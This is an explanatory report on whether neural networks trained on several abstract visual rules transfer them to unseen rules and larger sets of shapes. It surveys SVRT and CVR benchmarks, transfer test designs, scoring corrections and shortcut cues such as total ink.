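# Whether neural networks trained on several abstract visual rules transfer them to unseen tasks and to larger numbers of shapes

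## What is an abstract visual rule, and what would transferring it mean?

An abstract visual rule is a condition on how the shapes in an image relate to each other, whatever those shapes are. For example, the rule "two shapes match" is true of two circles, two stars, or two copies of a newly invented scribble. Researchers in computer vision and cognitive science use such rules to test whether a neural network has learned something general from its training images or only what those images look like. The question here is whether training a network on several of these rules helps it with a rule that was missing from its training, or with images that contain more shapes than those it was trained on.

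An elementary rule concerns one relation. This report uses three as examples throughout: identity (two shapes match), counting (there are, say, four shapes) and containment (one shape lies inside another). A composed rule joins two or more elementary rules, as in "a small shape lies inside a large one and has the same outline".

*Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes relational concepts from perceptual ones. A single object can be a cup because it looks like other cups, but similarity requires at least two objects. Counting fits this distinction slightly awkwardly, because an image with one shape also has a count, and the count belongs to the whole collection rather than to any pair. It is still an abstract rule, because replacing each shape with a different one leaves the count unchanged.

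### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), the starting point for much of the later work. In each of its 23 problems, the learner sorts small black-and-white images into two categories and has to work out the rule from labelled examples. A program draws the shapes at random as irregular closed outlines, so memorising them doesn't help.

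Problem 1 is about identity. Every image has two shapes, which match in one category and differ in the other. Problem 4 is about containment, with a small shape either inside or outside a big one. Counting appears only in combination with other relations, as in problem 7, where every image has six shapes that form three matching pairs in one category and two matching triples in the other. People who learned a rule needed about six images on average, while the learning programs of 2011 still failed on several problems after 10,000.

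The usual division of the 23 problems comes from Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), who sorted them in *Not-So-CLEVR* by the wording of their descriptions. Problems described with "same" or "identical" went into the same-different group, and those described with phrases like "left of" or "touching" went into the spatial-relations group. Convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition design of the time, did consistently worse on the same-different problems. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) instead grouped the problems by how much data and how deep a network each one needed. This moved problems 6 and 17 from the spatial group to the same-different group. Both ask about distances, but the network has to work out which shapes match before it knows which distances to compare. The division is therefore not sharp,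 and composed rules can fall into either group.

The SVRT has two weaknesses for studying transfer. First, as Kim and colleagues pointed out, its problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules (problem 2 always has one large and one small item, while problem 1 has two of equal size), so a network may find one problem harder for reasons unrelated to the rule. Second, each problem has a fixed number of shapes (two, three, four or six) in both categories, so no single problem can show what happens when a network trained on few shapes is tested on many. Kim and colleagues built a follow-up test with two to six items per image, but they trained a new network for each number, so they measured how hard each number was to learn, not whether learning transfers from one number to another.

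### How a network takes in an image

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The designs below all learn this way, but they differ in what they treat as the pieces of an image and how they compare two pieces.

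A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever that pattern occurs. Pooling then merges the responses from neighbouring positions, for instance by keeping the largest, and the next layer slides its own filters over what is left. Units higher up respond to bigger and more complicated patterns. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, describe the result as translation invariant: a pattern counts the same wherever it sits. That is excellent for recognising a dog. For identity it is less obviously helpful, because information about two shapes in opposite corners comes together only in the late layers, and nothing in the design makes the network compare them. (ResNets, which appear in many of the experiments, are deep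 convolutional networks with extra connections that carry a layer's input past it.)

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which doesn't use sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a vector that marks the patch's position, and feeds the sequence to a transformer, the design behind language models. In every layer, self-attention lets each patch draw information from all the others, so even opposite corners can exchange information in the first layer. However, the network has almost no built-in information about two-dimensional layout and must learn from data which patches are neighbours. The patches also don't correspond to shapes, so an image 224 pixels wide and high, cut into 16-pixel squares, yields 196 patches whether it shows two shapes or twenty.

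Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, put the comparison into the architecture itself. Their relation network takes a list of "objects" o₁ to oₙ and computes

answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

Here g is a small network that takes two objects at a time, the sum runs over all pairs, and f is another small network that turns the total into an answer. Since the same g handles every pair, the network has to learn a relation only once, and the order in which the shapes are listed doesn't change the total. When the input was pixels, Santoro and colleagues first ran a convolutional network and treated each cell of its final grid as an object, so an "object" could be a stretch of background or half a shape. Kim and colleagues found that a relation network had trouble learning sameness and tended to overfit to the items it had trained on.

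Object-slot models are designed to represent each object in an image separately. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version. A convolutional network first computes features for every position in the image. The model then divides the positions among a set of vectors called slots over several rounds. In each round, every position distributes a total weight of one across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The model then updates each slot using mainly the features of the positions where that slot has high weight. If this works, each slot ends up describing one object. The slots all start as random draws from the same distribution and share one update rule, so any slot can represent any object, and an experimenter can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained the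 model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten.

Several later models add a relational bottleneck, which passes on only the relations between slots, not their contents. A rule learned from circles therefore cannot depend on the shapes being circles. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) build on this idea, but they note that ordinary slot attention needs a preset number of slots, which limits it when the number of objects varies. They also still consider the gap between fitting the training images and generalising systematically to be one of the field's central problems.

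### One network for several rules

Kim and colleagues trained separate networks for each of the 23 problems. Joint training instead trains one network on several tasks at once, adjusting a single set of weights to reduce the total error across them. The aim is for the network to learn shared skills once, such as telling where one outline stops and the next begins, and use them for every rule that needs them.

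The same image can have different correct answers under different rules. Two matching blobs side by side satisfy an identity rule but not a containment rule, so a network that receives only the image cannot answer correctly for both. A task token, an extra input that specifies which rule to apply, solves this. Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022), who reorganised and extended the SVRT's rules in *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, faced a similar ambiguity. In their problems, the network must pick which of four images breaks the rule. When the colours are random, an image can happen to be the odd one out in colour while the rule is about size, so they gave the network a vector for each rule. Santoro and colleagues' relation network similarly adds the question, q, as an input to its pair function, which becomes g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q).

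A token can identify a rule only if the network has trained on that rule. The token for an unfamiliar rule is an arbitrary vector with no learned meaning, so any test on such a rule must work around this. A question in words has less of this problem, because a new sentence can reuse words the network has already learned.

### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a network has trained jointly on identity (whether two shapes match) and containment (whether one shape lies inside another), using images of two to four smooth blobs. Researchers could then test it in several ways.

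| What is new | Test image | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shapes | Two identical jagged stars | Do two shapes match? |
| The rule | Two blobs whose outlines meet | Do two shapes touch? |
| The combination of rules | Two identical blobs, one with a small blob inside it | Do two shapes match, and does one of them contain another? |
| The number of shapes | Nine blobs, two of them identical | Do two shapes match? |

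The jagged stars are a control. If a network can match blobs but not stars, it has learned something about blobs and doesn't yet have an abstract rule to transfer. The discussion below covers transfer to a new rule or combination, and transfer to more shapes.

For years convolutional networks did badly even on the control. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) reported an experiment by the cognitive scientists Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers in which thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often cut a network's accuracy from near-perfect to barely above chance. Gupta and colleagues have since shown that convolutional networks can do better when trained with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt to a new task after a few examples. When they trained a fairly shallow convolutional network on nine kinds of shape and tested it on a tenth, it got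 about 95 percent right or better for all but three of the ten kinds. They call each kind of shape a "task", but the rule was same-different every time, so the result concerns new shapes and not new rules.

Going from four shapes to nine is a different demand from applying a new rule. The number of pairs to check rises from 6 to 36. The rule itself can also become ambiguous. In an image of two shapes, "two shapes match" and "all the shapes match" are equivalent, so training only on pairs doesn't determine which rule the network should extend to larger numbers. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) likewise lists extrapolation, where the test uses attribute values that never occurred in training, separately from domain transfer, where a concept has to be applied to a different kind of material. There is no reason to expect success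 at one to bring success at the other. For example, a model with seven slots might apply a new rule to six shapes without error and still have no slot for a ninth.

### When a shortcut passes for a rule

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the training images without the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller. Testing on more images of the same kind cannot reveal either shortcut, because that requires images in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

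A network can appear to count shapes by measuring total ink, the number of pixels the shapes cover. If every shape covers 200 pixels, three shapes make 600 pixels, four make 800 and five make 1,000, so a network that answers "four" whenever the ink falls between 700 and 900 will never make a mistake in training. But it will also answer "four" when shown two shapes of 400 pixels each. Ink also grows as shapes are added, so a network that compares ink can keep correctly answering "which image has more?" well beyond the numbers it trained on. Success with larger sets is therefore evidence of counting only if the experimenter has controlled for total ink.

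Holding one visual quantity constant can make another vary with the number of shapes. Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to label images of one or two white circles "few" and images of six or seven "many". In one set of images, they held the total circumference constant. If that total is C, each of N circles has radius C/(2πN), and the total white area is C²/(4πN), which shrinks as N grows. On other kinds of image, networks trained on this set often gave inverted answers, "many" for the small numbers and "few" for the large ones. Kajić and Nematzadeh conjecture that the networks had relied on white area. That seems right, because a weak sense of number would produce scattered errors, while a consistent reversal suggests a cue whose usual relation to number was reversed in training.

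Current systems may be less reliant on this cue. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven vision-language models, which take in both images and text, count objects. With the total area fixed, accuracy rose slightly for the stronger models and by twelve points for the weaker ones. This result is not conclusive, because the fixed total equals the area of a hundred ordinary-sized objects. Every image with fewer than a hundred objects therefore had larger objects than the uncontrolled version, and larger objects may be easier to count.

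Simpler cues can also stand in for containment and identity. Fleuret and colleagues equalised the average number of black pixels between categories, but other cues remained. In problem 8, where one category has a small shape inside a large one, the black pixels are less spread out when the shapes are nested, and a threshold on that spread alone sorts the images with 9 percent error. In problem 15, four shapes sit at the corners of a square, and the task is to tell whether they are identical. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect that deep networks solve it without comparing any two shapes, by using the overall figure, which looks like a regular square when the shapes match and like a trapezoid when they differ.

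## How is transfer measured?

Suppose again that a network has trained jointly on identity and containment, and a researcher wants to know whether this helps it with contact (whether two shapes touch). The researcher can test the network on contact without further training, or train it on contact and check whether it learns faster than a network with no earlier training. These tests measure different things, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other. Most experiments on transfer follow one of five designs.

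| Design | Training beforehand | During the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot test | Other rules | All weights stay fixed |
| Frozen transfer | Other rules | A small new output part learns the held-out rule, and the rest stays fixed |
| Fine-tuning on few examples | Other rules, or images without labels | All weights can change, but labelled examples are scarce |
| Parts, then composition | Elementary rules | All weights can change while the network learns the composed rule |
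| Set-size extrapolation | The same rule with few shapes | All weights stay fixed, and the images contain more shapes |

### What each design can show

Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018) tested zero-shot transfer in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, using their COG dataset of 44 tasks about short sequences of images. They trained networks on 43 of the tasks, leaving out a different one each time, and tested them on the missing task. Average accuracy was 85.4 percent on held-out tasks and 95.7 percent on trained ones, compared with 26.7 percent for guessing. A high zero-shot score is strong evidence of transfer because the network cannot learn the rule during the test. A low score is harder to interpret, since the network may lack the rule, or it may have the necessary skills but no way of telling which rule to apply.

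Frozen transfer removes that ambiguity because labelled examples of the new task define the rule. In *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020) used it to test the PrediNet, a module that computes relations between pairs of objects. Each of their networks had a convolutional layer, a central module and a small output network. The researchers first trained all three parts on one set of tasks. They then froze the convolutional layer and the central module, reset the output network to random weights, and trained only the output network on the new task.

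A good score here shows that a small output network can learn the new rule from the information the frozen part supplies, but not that the frozen part computes the rule itself. Where Shanahan and colleagues used a task token, they added it after the central module, so the frozen part produced the same features for every task and the output network had to select among them. The output network has to be small because a powerful one could learn the rule from almost any features that preserve the image.

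Researchers who fine-tune a network measure transfer by how few examples it needs. Zerroug and colleagues gave their networks between 20 and 1,000 problems per rule and averaged the accuracies, weighting each by 1/(1 + ln n) for n problems. Accuracy after 20 problems therefore counts about twice as much as accuracy after 1,000. But familiarity with the images alone can reduce the number of examples a network needs. A ResNet trained separately on each rule got 28.0 percent right after 20 problems, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When it was first trained on a million of the dataset's images without labels, it got 40.5 percent.

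Zerroug and colleagues also trained networks on elementary rules, fine-tuned them on compositions of those rules, and compared them with networks that learned the compositions from scratch. A gain means that training on the elementary rules helped, though it could again come partly from having seen more images. In the reverse test, they took networks that scored above 80 percent on a composition and tested them on its elementary rules without fine-tuning. If a network judges "inside, with the same outline" by checking containment and identity separately, it should manage either one alone, but if it has learned one cue for the whole combination, it probably won't, despite its high score on the composition.

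Tests of set-size extrapolation keep the rule the same and increase only the number of shapes. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of 2 to 10 switches and tested them on up to 20. In one task, the network decides whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. This is a good choice because a rough estimate of the total is useless when every additional pressed switch flips the answer. The task also has the same two possible answers for any number of switches. A network trained to output the labels "one" to "ten" would fail on fifteen whatever it had learned, because it has no label for it. In another task, the switches raise or lower a running value, which Madan and colleagues kept modulo 3 so that larger images never required an unfamiliar value.

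A good score above the training range does not show that a network would succeed at every size. Madan and colleagues make this point about one of their own tests, which they describe as moderate extrapolation from nearby counts. Networks trained on graphs with one to six roots (points where a curve crosses the horizontal axis) had to find seven to ten.

### The naming problem

The token for an untrained rule has no learned meaning, so a zero-shot test that used that token would measure only how the network reacts to noise. The researcher has to specify the rule in some other way.

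Yang and colleagues gave their networks instructions in English, which is one way to specify a task. This tests language as well as vision, so a network that misinterprets the instructions will fail even if it could have carried out the task.

A researcher can also specify a new task by recombining known tokens. In *COGITAO* (2025), Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues had networks transform objects on a grid, and specified each task as a sequence of tokens, such as one for "move up" followed by one for "rotate". The sequence in the test was new, but every token in it had occurred in training. This method can specify new combinations of known rules but not a new elementary rule such as "touching", which no arrangement of the tokens for identity and containment can express.

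The remaining solution is to show examples. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) gave the network a sample row of three panels that followed a rule it hadn't been trained on, for instance that all the objects have the same shape. They then gave it two more rows, only one of which followed that rule. The network turned each row into a vector and chose the row whose vector was closer to the sample's. Examples can specify any rule that a row of panels can illustrate, but this test requires less than applying the rule. The network only has to place rows that share a rule closer together than rows that don't, without producing or checking anything.

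### Comparing scores

Raw accuracy is misleading when guessing already earns a lot. A chance-corrected score deals with this by measuring how much of the network's advantage over guessing survives on the held-out task:

score = (held-out accuracy − chance) / (trained accuracy − chance)

If a network gets 95 percent on the trained rules and 75 percent on the held-out rule, and guessing gives 50 percent, the corrected score is (75 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 25/45, or about 0.56. Dividing 75 by 95 would give 0.79, which is too high, since a network that guessed would get 50/95, or 0.53. A corrected score of 0 means the network does no better than guessing on the held-out rule, 1 means it does as well as on the trained rules, and a negative score means it is systematically wrong. For Yang and colleagues' averages, the corrected score is (85.4 − 26.7)/(95.7 − 26.7), or about 0.85.

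When trained accuracy is close to chance, the corrected score has a tiny denominator, so small changes in accuracy change the score a lot. The score also falls if the held-out rule is harder than the trained ones, even if the network does as well on it as it would have after training on it. Yang and colleagues largely avoided this second problem by leaving out each of the 44 tasks in turn, so that both averages cover the same tasks.

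The correction also doesn't make scores for different kinds of answer comparable. In COGITAO, the network has to produce a whole grid, and the main measure, exact match, counts an answer as right only if every cell is correct. A network that got each of the 400 cells in a 20 by 20 grid right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole grid right less than 2 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). In Shang and colleagues' two-way choice, random answers are right 50 percent of the time on average.

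Subtracting chance makes exact-match and two-way-choice scores both start at zero, but partial knowledge still affects them differently. Suppose a network moves an object to the right place but fails to rotate it. It scores zero on exact match, but it could always pick the correct grid over one with the object in the wrong place. So the same ability could produce 0 percent on exact match and 90 percent on a two-way choice.

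Scoring cell by cell can also mislead. On one held-out combination in COGITAO, a network got about 92 percent of cells right but no entire grid. Most of those cells were empty background, and its accuracy on cells occupied by objects was only 29 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as language models grow, their exact-match scores can jump suddenly while the probability of each correct piece of text improves smoothly. A sudden collapse on held-out combinations may likewise be a gradual decline that looks sudden because the measure is strict.

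### What counts as unseen?

A held-out rule may be new only in that the network wasn't trained on that exact rule. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measure how much a test differs from training. Their images vary in labelled factors such as size, shape and colour, and their index is the number of factors that a test image is guaranteed to share with its closest training image. If the test image is a small blue cube and training included small blue balls, the closest match shares two factors. If the closest training image was a large blue ball, it shares one. An index of zero means the test involves values that never occurred in training.

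Across more than 5,000 training runs, accuracy mostly rose with the index, even though Camposampiero and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed. No network generalised properly when the index was zero. On some datasets, most networks were almost perfect when test images shared two or more factors with a training image, but did poorly when the images shared only one. Two research groups could therefore both test "unseen combinations" and reach opposite conclusions. The factors are attributes of objects, not relations among them, so the result applies to abstract rules only by analogy, though the analogy seems close.

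COG's 44 tasks are built from eight operators, such as selecting an object or testing whether two attributes are equal. A held-out task probably arranges familiar operators in a new way, so the score of 0.85 measures how well a network recombines skills more than how well it learns a new relation.

Shang and colleagues criticise an older benchmark, Procedurally Generated Matrices, on similar grounds. Its held-out items mix trained and untrained rules, so a network may be able to answer using only the trained ones. In their own items, each row follows a single rule, and they withhold 5 of their 40 rules from training completely. This is a stricter test, but each rule still applies a relation to an attribute. In their example, a network tested on "constant shape" may have trained on "constant number" and on a different rule about shape, so only the pairing of "constant" with shape is new.

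In COGITAO, moving an object up and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it and then moving it up. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues therefore left both orders out of training, since the network could otherwise have trained on the held-out task with its steps reversed.

### Controls

Interpreting a transfer score requires a comparison network. Shang and colleagues tested their networks before and after training on rules. They also ran the test on the raw pixels, which gave an error of 47.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the images themselves provided very little useful information. For frozen transfer, Shanahan and colleagues compared learning with and without the earlier training, and checked whether the trained convolutional layer alone could explain the gain. A frozen network with random weights would be a useful additional comparison, because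 random features can be surprisingly informative. A network trained separately on the held-out rule shows how high the score could reasonably go.

Negative examples (images that break the rule) need balancing. In Shanahan and colleagues' tasks, half the images satisfy the rule. Among those that don't, pairs with the same colour but different shapes, or the same shape but different colours, are as common as pairs that differ in both. Otherwise a network could judge identity by colour alone. Yang and colleagues chose the answer first and then generated images to fit it, so that no answer was much more common than the rest. Balance matters particularly for transfer because if a shortcut such as colour gives the right answer for both the trained and the held-out rule, a network can get an excellent transfer score without having learned either.

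A fair comparison between joint and single-rule training also depends on how much data each network gets. Zerroug and colleagues count problems per rule, and their dataset has 103 rules. At 1,000 problems per rule, a jointly trained network sees 103,000 problems and a network trained on one rule sees 1,000. This is a reasonable test of whether data from other rules is useful, but it cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more images. Giving each network 1,000 problems in total would separate them, but it would leave the joint network with fewer than ten problems per rule.

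Increasing the number of shapes usually changes something else in the image. Going from 4 shapes to 16 on a fixed canvas makes the image four times as dense, unless the shapes shrink to a quarter of their area. Doubling the canvas's width and height keeps both shape size and density constant, but the larger canvas is unfamiliar to the network. Madan and colleagues enlarged the canvas along with the number of objects in a visual search task, and in their switch tasks they varied image resolution separately from the number of switches. An easy extra check is to test the network on the large canvas with only a few shapes. If it fails there too, the number of shapes isn't the cause.

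Finally, researchers should report every run. Yang and colleagues trained ten networks for each held-out task and reported only the highest accuracy, so 85.4 percent is an average of best results. A typical network presumably did worse, though it is unclear by how much. When they trained 50 identically configured networks on all the tasks, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and accuracy on an unpractised task could easily vary more. By contrast, Shanahan and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and Shang and colleagues over 15 random choices of held-out rules. Selection can also happen within a run. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues averaged over five sets of transformations with three runs each, but in each run they kept the version of the network with the lowest error on a validation set of held-out tasks. The held-out tasks therefore helped to choose the network, even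 though the test images were new.

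## Does training on many tasks help a network learn each rule?

Training one network on many rules usually helps it learn each rule when examples are plentiful, but usually hurts when examples are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from Compositional Visual Relations (CVR), a benchmark by Zerroug and colleagues. Every rule in this comparison occurs in training, so the results show how well networks learn rules, not whether they can apply rules they weren't trained on.

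### The CVR benchmark

CVR has odd-one-out problems for 103 rules, and guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. Nine of the rules are elementary, one each for shape, position, size, colour, rotation, flip (whether a shape is mirrored), count, containment and contact. Of the 94 composed rules, 65 combine two different relations, 20 use a single relation more than once, and 9 combine three or four.

One composed rule is that objects with the same shape also have the same size. Every image contains two objects of one shape and two of another, and two of the four objects are large. In the three images that follow the rule, both objects of one shape are large and both objects of the other are small. In the odd one out, each shape appears once large and once small. All four images therefore have the same mix of shapes and the same mix of sizes, so a network that looks only at shape or only at size can't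 identify the odd one out.

The elementary rules can be much easier. For the size rule, each image contains one object, and the network only has to find the object that differs in size from the other three.

Zerroug and colleagues trained their networks either on the rules together, with a task token, or on each rule separately. They mainly compared ResNet-50 with ViT-small, a vision transformer with about as many adjustable weights. They also tested versions of both that were first trained on unlabeled CVR images. In this self-supervised pretraining, the network learns to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image.

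In *Predictive Reasoning with Augmented Anomaly Contrastive Learning for Compositional Visual Relations*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report joint and separate scores for sixteen networks on the benchmark, including results for 10,000 problems per rule. Their own network, PR-A2CL, predicts each image's features from those of the others, and the odd one out should be the hardest to predict.

### Joint against separate training

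In each cell, the score for joint training comes first and the score for separate training second, both in percent.

| Network | 20 problems per rule | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 27.5 / 28.0 | 29.9 / 32.5 | 59.2 / 44.8 | 93.7 / 84.0 |
| ViT-small | 27.3 / 28.6 | 28.0 / 30.9 | 31.4 / 35.1 | 58.7 / 42.5 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 44.3 / 40.5 | 55.3 / 52.9 | 79.2 / 67.7 | 93.1 / 90.8 |
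| ViT-small, self-supervised | 39.3 / 46.7 | 40.8 / 54.8 | 60.7 / 65.5 | 81.6 / 76.1 |
| PR-A2CL | 47.4 / 47.2 | 62.3 / 61.0 | 91.8 / 91.0 | 97.1 / 95.9 |

With 1,000 problems per rule, joint training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.8 to 59.2 percent but lowered ViT-small's from 35.1 to 31.4. Zerroug and colleagues' results show that ResNet-50 without pretraining benefited only with 500 or more problems per rule, although they describe the pattern as consistent across amounts of data. With 100 problems per rule, separate training was slightly better. Joint training therefore raised this network's sample-efficiency score, which gives more weight to results from few examples, only from 33.7 to 36.0.

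Whether joint training hurt ViT-small also depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 problems per rule, joint training helped it by 16 points. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that transformers struggle here because CVR's shapes are outlines without texture, which are hard to detect and group once the image is cut into patches. If so, ViT-small may need a lot of data to detect the shapes, and examples of other rules would help it little until it can.

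The wider set of networks follows the same pattern. With 20 problems per rule, twelve of the sixteen did worse with joint training, and the four that did better were also the four most accurate. With 1,000 problems per rule, thirteen did better, and with 10,000, all sixteen did. Joint training may hurt at 20 problems per rule partly because the network must also learn what 103 task tokens mean from only 20 examples of each.

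Self-supervised pretraining made joint training useful to ResNet-50 at every amount of data, even 20 problems per rule. The pretraining presumably teaches the network to recognise outlines, so it can use its labelled examples to learn rules. But the pretraining images came from CVR, so even the separately trained networks had probably seen images made for other rules. Pretraining on CVR images also worked better than pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After joint training with 20 problems per rule, ResNet-50 reached 44.3 percent with self-supervised pretraining and 32.0 percent with ImageNet pretraining.

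A network designed for several kinds of puzzle doesn't necessarily gain from joint training either. In *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2023) built SCAR, a network that adapts its structure to the number of images in a problem. They trained it on matrix puzzles, analogies and odd-one-out problems, and report that it reused knowledge between them. But when Li and colleagues tested SCAR on CVR with 1,000 problems per rule, it scored 29.4 percent with joint training and 32.3 percent with separate training. SCAR has only about a fiftieth as many weights as ResNet-50, so its size may be the limitation. *A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2024) also reports useful transfer between kinds of puzzle. It presents each whole problem as a single image, a format that was hard for existing networks.

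### Is it the variety or the extra images?

For the same number of problems per rule, joint training gives a network 103 times as many images as separate training, so its gains could come from quantity alone. The published scores do allow a rough comparison at equal totals. Joint training with 100 problems per rule gives a network 10,300 problems altogether, and ResNet-50 scored 29.9 percent that way. With 10,000 problems about a single rule, it averaged 84.0 percent. For learning one particular rule, examples of that rule are clearly worth far more than examples of others. (Joint training is still much cheaper for someone who needs all 103 rules, because separate training at that level takes over a million problems.)

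When ResNet-50 was trained on each rule separately, its accuracy rose from 44.8 percent with 1,000 problems to 84.0 percent with 10,000. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of problems, a separately trained network would need about 2,300 problems to match the 59.2 percent from joint training. By this estimate, 102,000 problems about other rules helped as much as 1,300 more problems about the rule itself. The straight line is an assumption, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion that problems about other rules help much less than problems about the rule itself.

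Li and colleagues say joint training helps because it effectively gives a network more data for each rule, since problems about colour and problems about size can both help with a rule that combines them. They add that separately trained networks generally do worse because they have too few examples. But in their own results at 20 problems per rule, where examples were scarcest, most networks did better when trained separately, which goes against this explanation.

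Joint training also helps the best network, PR-A2CL, very little, adding at most 3.5 points at any amount of data. With 20 problems per rule, it gained only 0.2 points at an accuracy of 47 percent, so the small gains aren't only due to near-perfect scores. PR-A2CL's training already includes altered copies of each image and an explicit objective to separate images that follow the rule from those that break it. Perhaps these provide some of the benefit that a plainer network gets from training on varied tasks.

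### Some rules gain and others lose

The effect of joint training differs greatly between rules, which an average over all 103 does not show. With 1,000 problems per rule, ResNet-50s trained separately on each rule were at chance on the elementary rules for shape, rotation and flip. Joint training raised them to 88, 74 and 73 percent, but it lowered accuracy on the elementary colour rule from 68 percent to 26, which is also chance. It also lowered colour accuracy from 95 percent to 27 for SCL-ResNet-18, the best of the networks without pretraining. SCL-ResNet-18 combines a smaller ResNet with a reasoning module designed for matrix puzzles.

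Colour varies at random in many of the other rules, so a jointly trained network may learn to ignore it. The task token is meant to prevent this by indicating when colour matters, but 1,000 colour problems among 103,000 were apparently too few. With 10,000 problems per rule, ResNet-50 scored above 80 percent on 93 of the 103 rules, so it must have learned some of the colour rules by then. The average score at 1,000 problems per rule doesn't show that joint training kept the network from learning a rule it could partly learn alone.

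### Comparison with people

Zerroug and colleagues also tested 21 people on 45 of the rules, 9 elementary and 36 composed. With 20 problems per rule, people averaged 78.7 percent. On the same rules, the jointly trained, self-supervised ResNet-50 scored 45.7 percent after 20 problems per rule and needed 1,000 per rule to reach 78.3 percent. People have a lifetime of visual experience, however, and the network's pretraining on a million images only partly makes up for that.

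Four years of work on specialised networks has greatly improved their accuracy after 1,000 problems per rule, but has hardly narrowed the gap with humans after 20. Li and colleagues give the human scores as 97.6 percent on elementary rules and 74.0 percent on composed ones. After 20 problems per rule, PR-A2CL scored 71.8 and 39.2 percent. Its average, weighted by the number of rules, was 45.7 percent, the same as ResNet-50's in 2022. After 1,000 problems per rule, PR-A2CL scored 99.3 and 89.1 percent, above both human averages.

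People aren't better on every rule. On one that combines contact and rotation, they scored 30 percent, barely above chance, while PR-A2CL scored 65.1 percent after training on 20 problems. Human scores for single rules are rough, because each person worked on six rules and only about three people tried each one.

### Learning the parts and learning the whole

If joint training helps networks because rules share parts, then training a network on elementary rules should help it learn compositions of those rules faster. Zerroug and colleagues tested this and found that most networks first trained on the elementary rules learned the compositions from fewer examples than networks trained from scratch. Convolutional networks gained the most.

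In the reverse test, networks trained on a composition were tested on its elementary rules, and all of them did worse on the rules than on the composition. Zerroug and colleagues conclude that networks can apply skills learned from elementary rules to a composition, but don't necessarily solve a composition by breaking it into those rules.

The networks may also have failed because the number of objects changed. The elementary size rule has one object per image, while the rule combining shape and size has four. A network might compare sizes correctly among four objects and still fail on an image with one because it has never seen such an image. Testing the elementary rules in four-object scenes would separate these explanations. The failure shows that the networks had no size comparison they could apply to every scene, but they may still have had one that worked with four objects.

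### Why counting looks like a shortcut

After joint training, all five networks without pretraining scored between 82 and 98 percent on the elementary counting rule with 1,000 problems, but they struggled with most compositions that involve counting. ResNet-50 scored 98 percent on counting and 88 percent on shape, but only 25 percent on rules that combine the two and 29 percent on rules that combine counting with size.

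Zerroug and colleagues suspect that the networks solve the elementary rule with a shortcut such as adding up all the pixels, which would explain why they fail on shape and count. In SVRT problem 7, which CVR generalises into a rule about shape and count, both categories have six shapes. Adding up the pixels therefore helps little, and the network has to count groups of matching shapes.

The evidence is indirect, though. Grouping six shapes by identity and then counting the groups is harder than counting six shapes, so a network that could count might still fail. ResNet-50 also scored 92 percent on rules combining count with contact, which would be difficult to do from total ink alone. Testing the elementary rule with ink held constant would show more directly whether the network counts.

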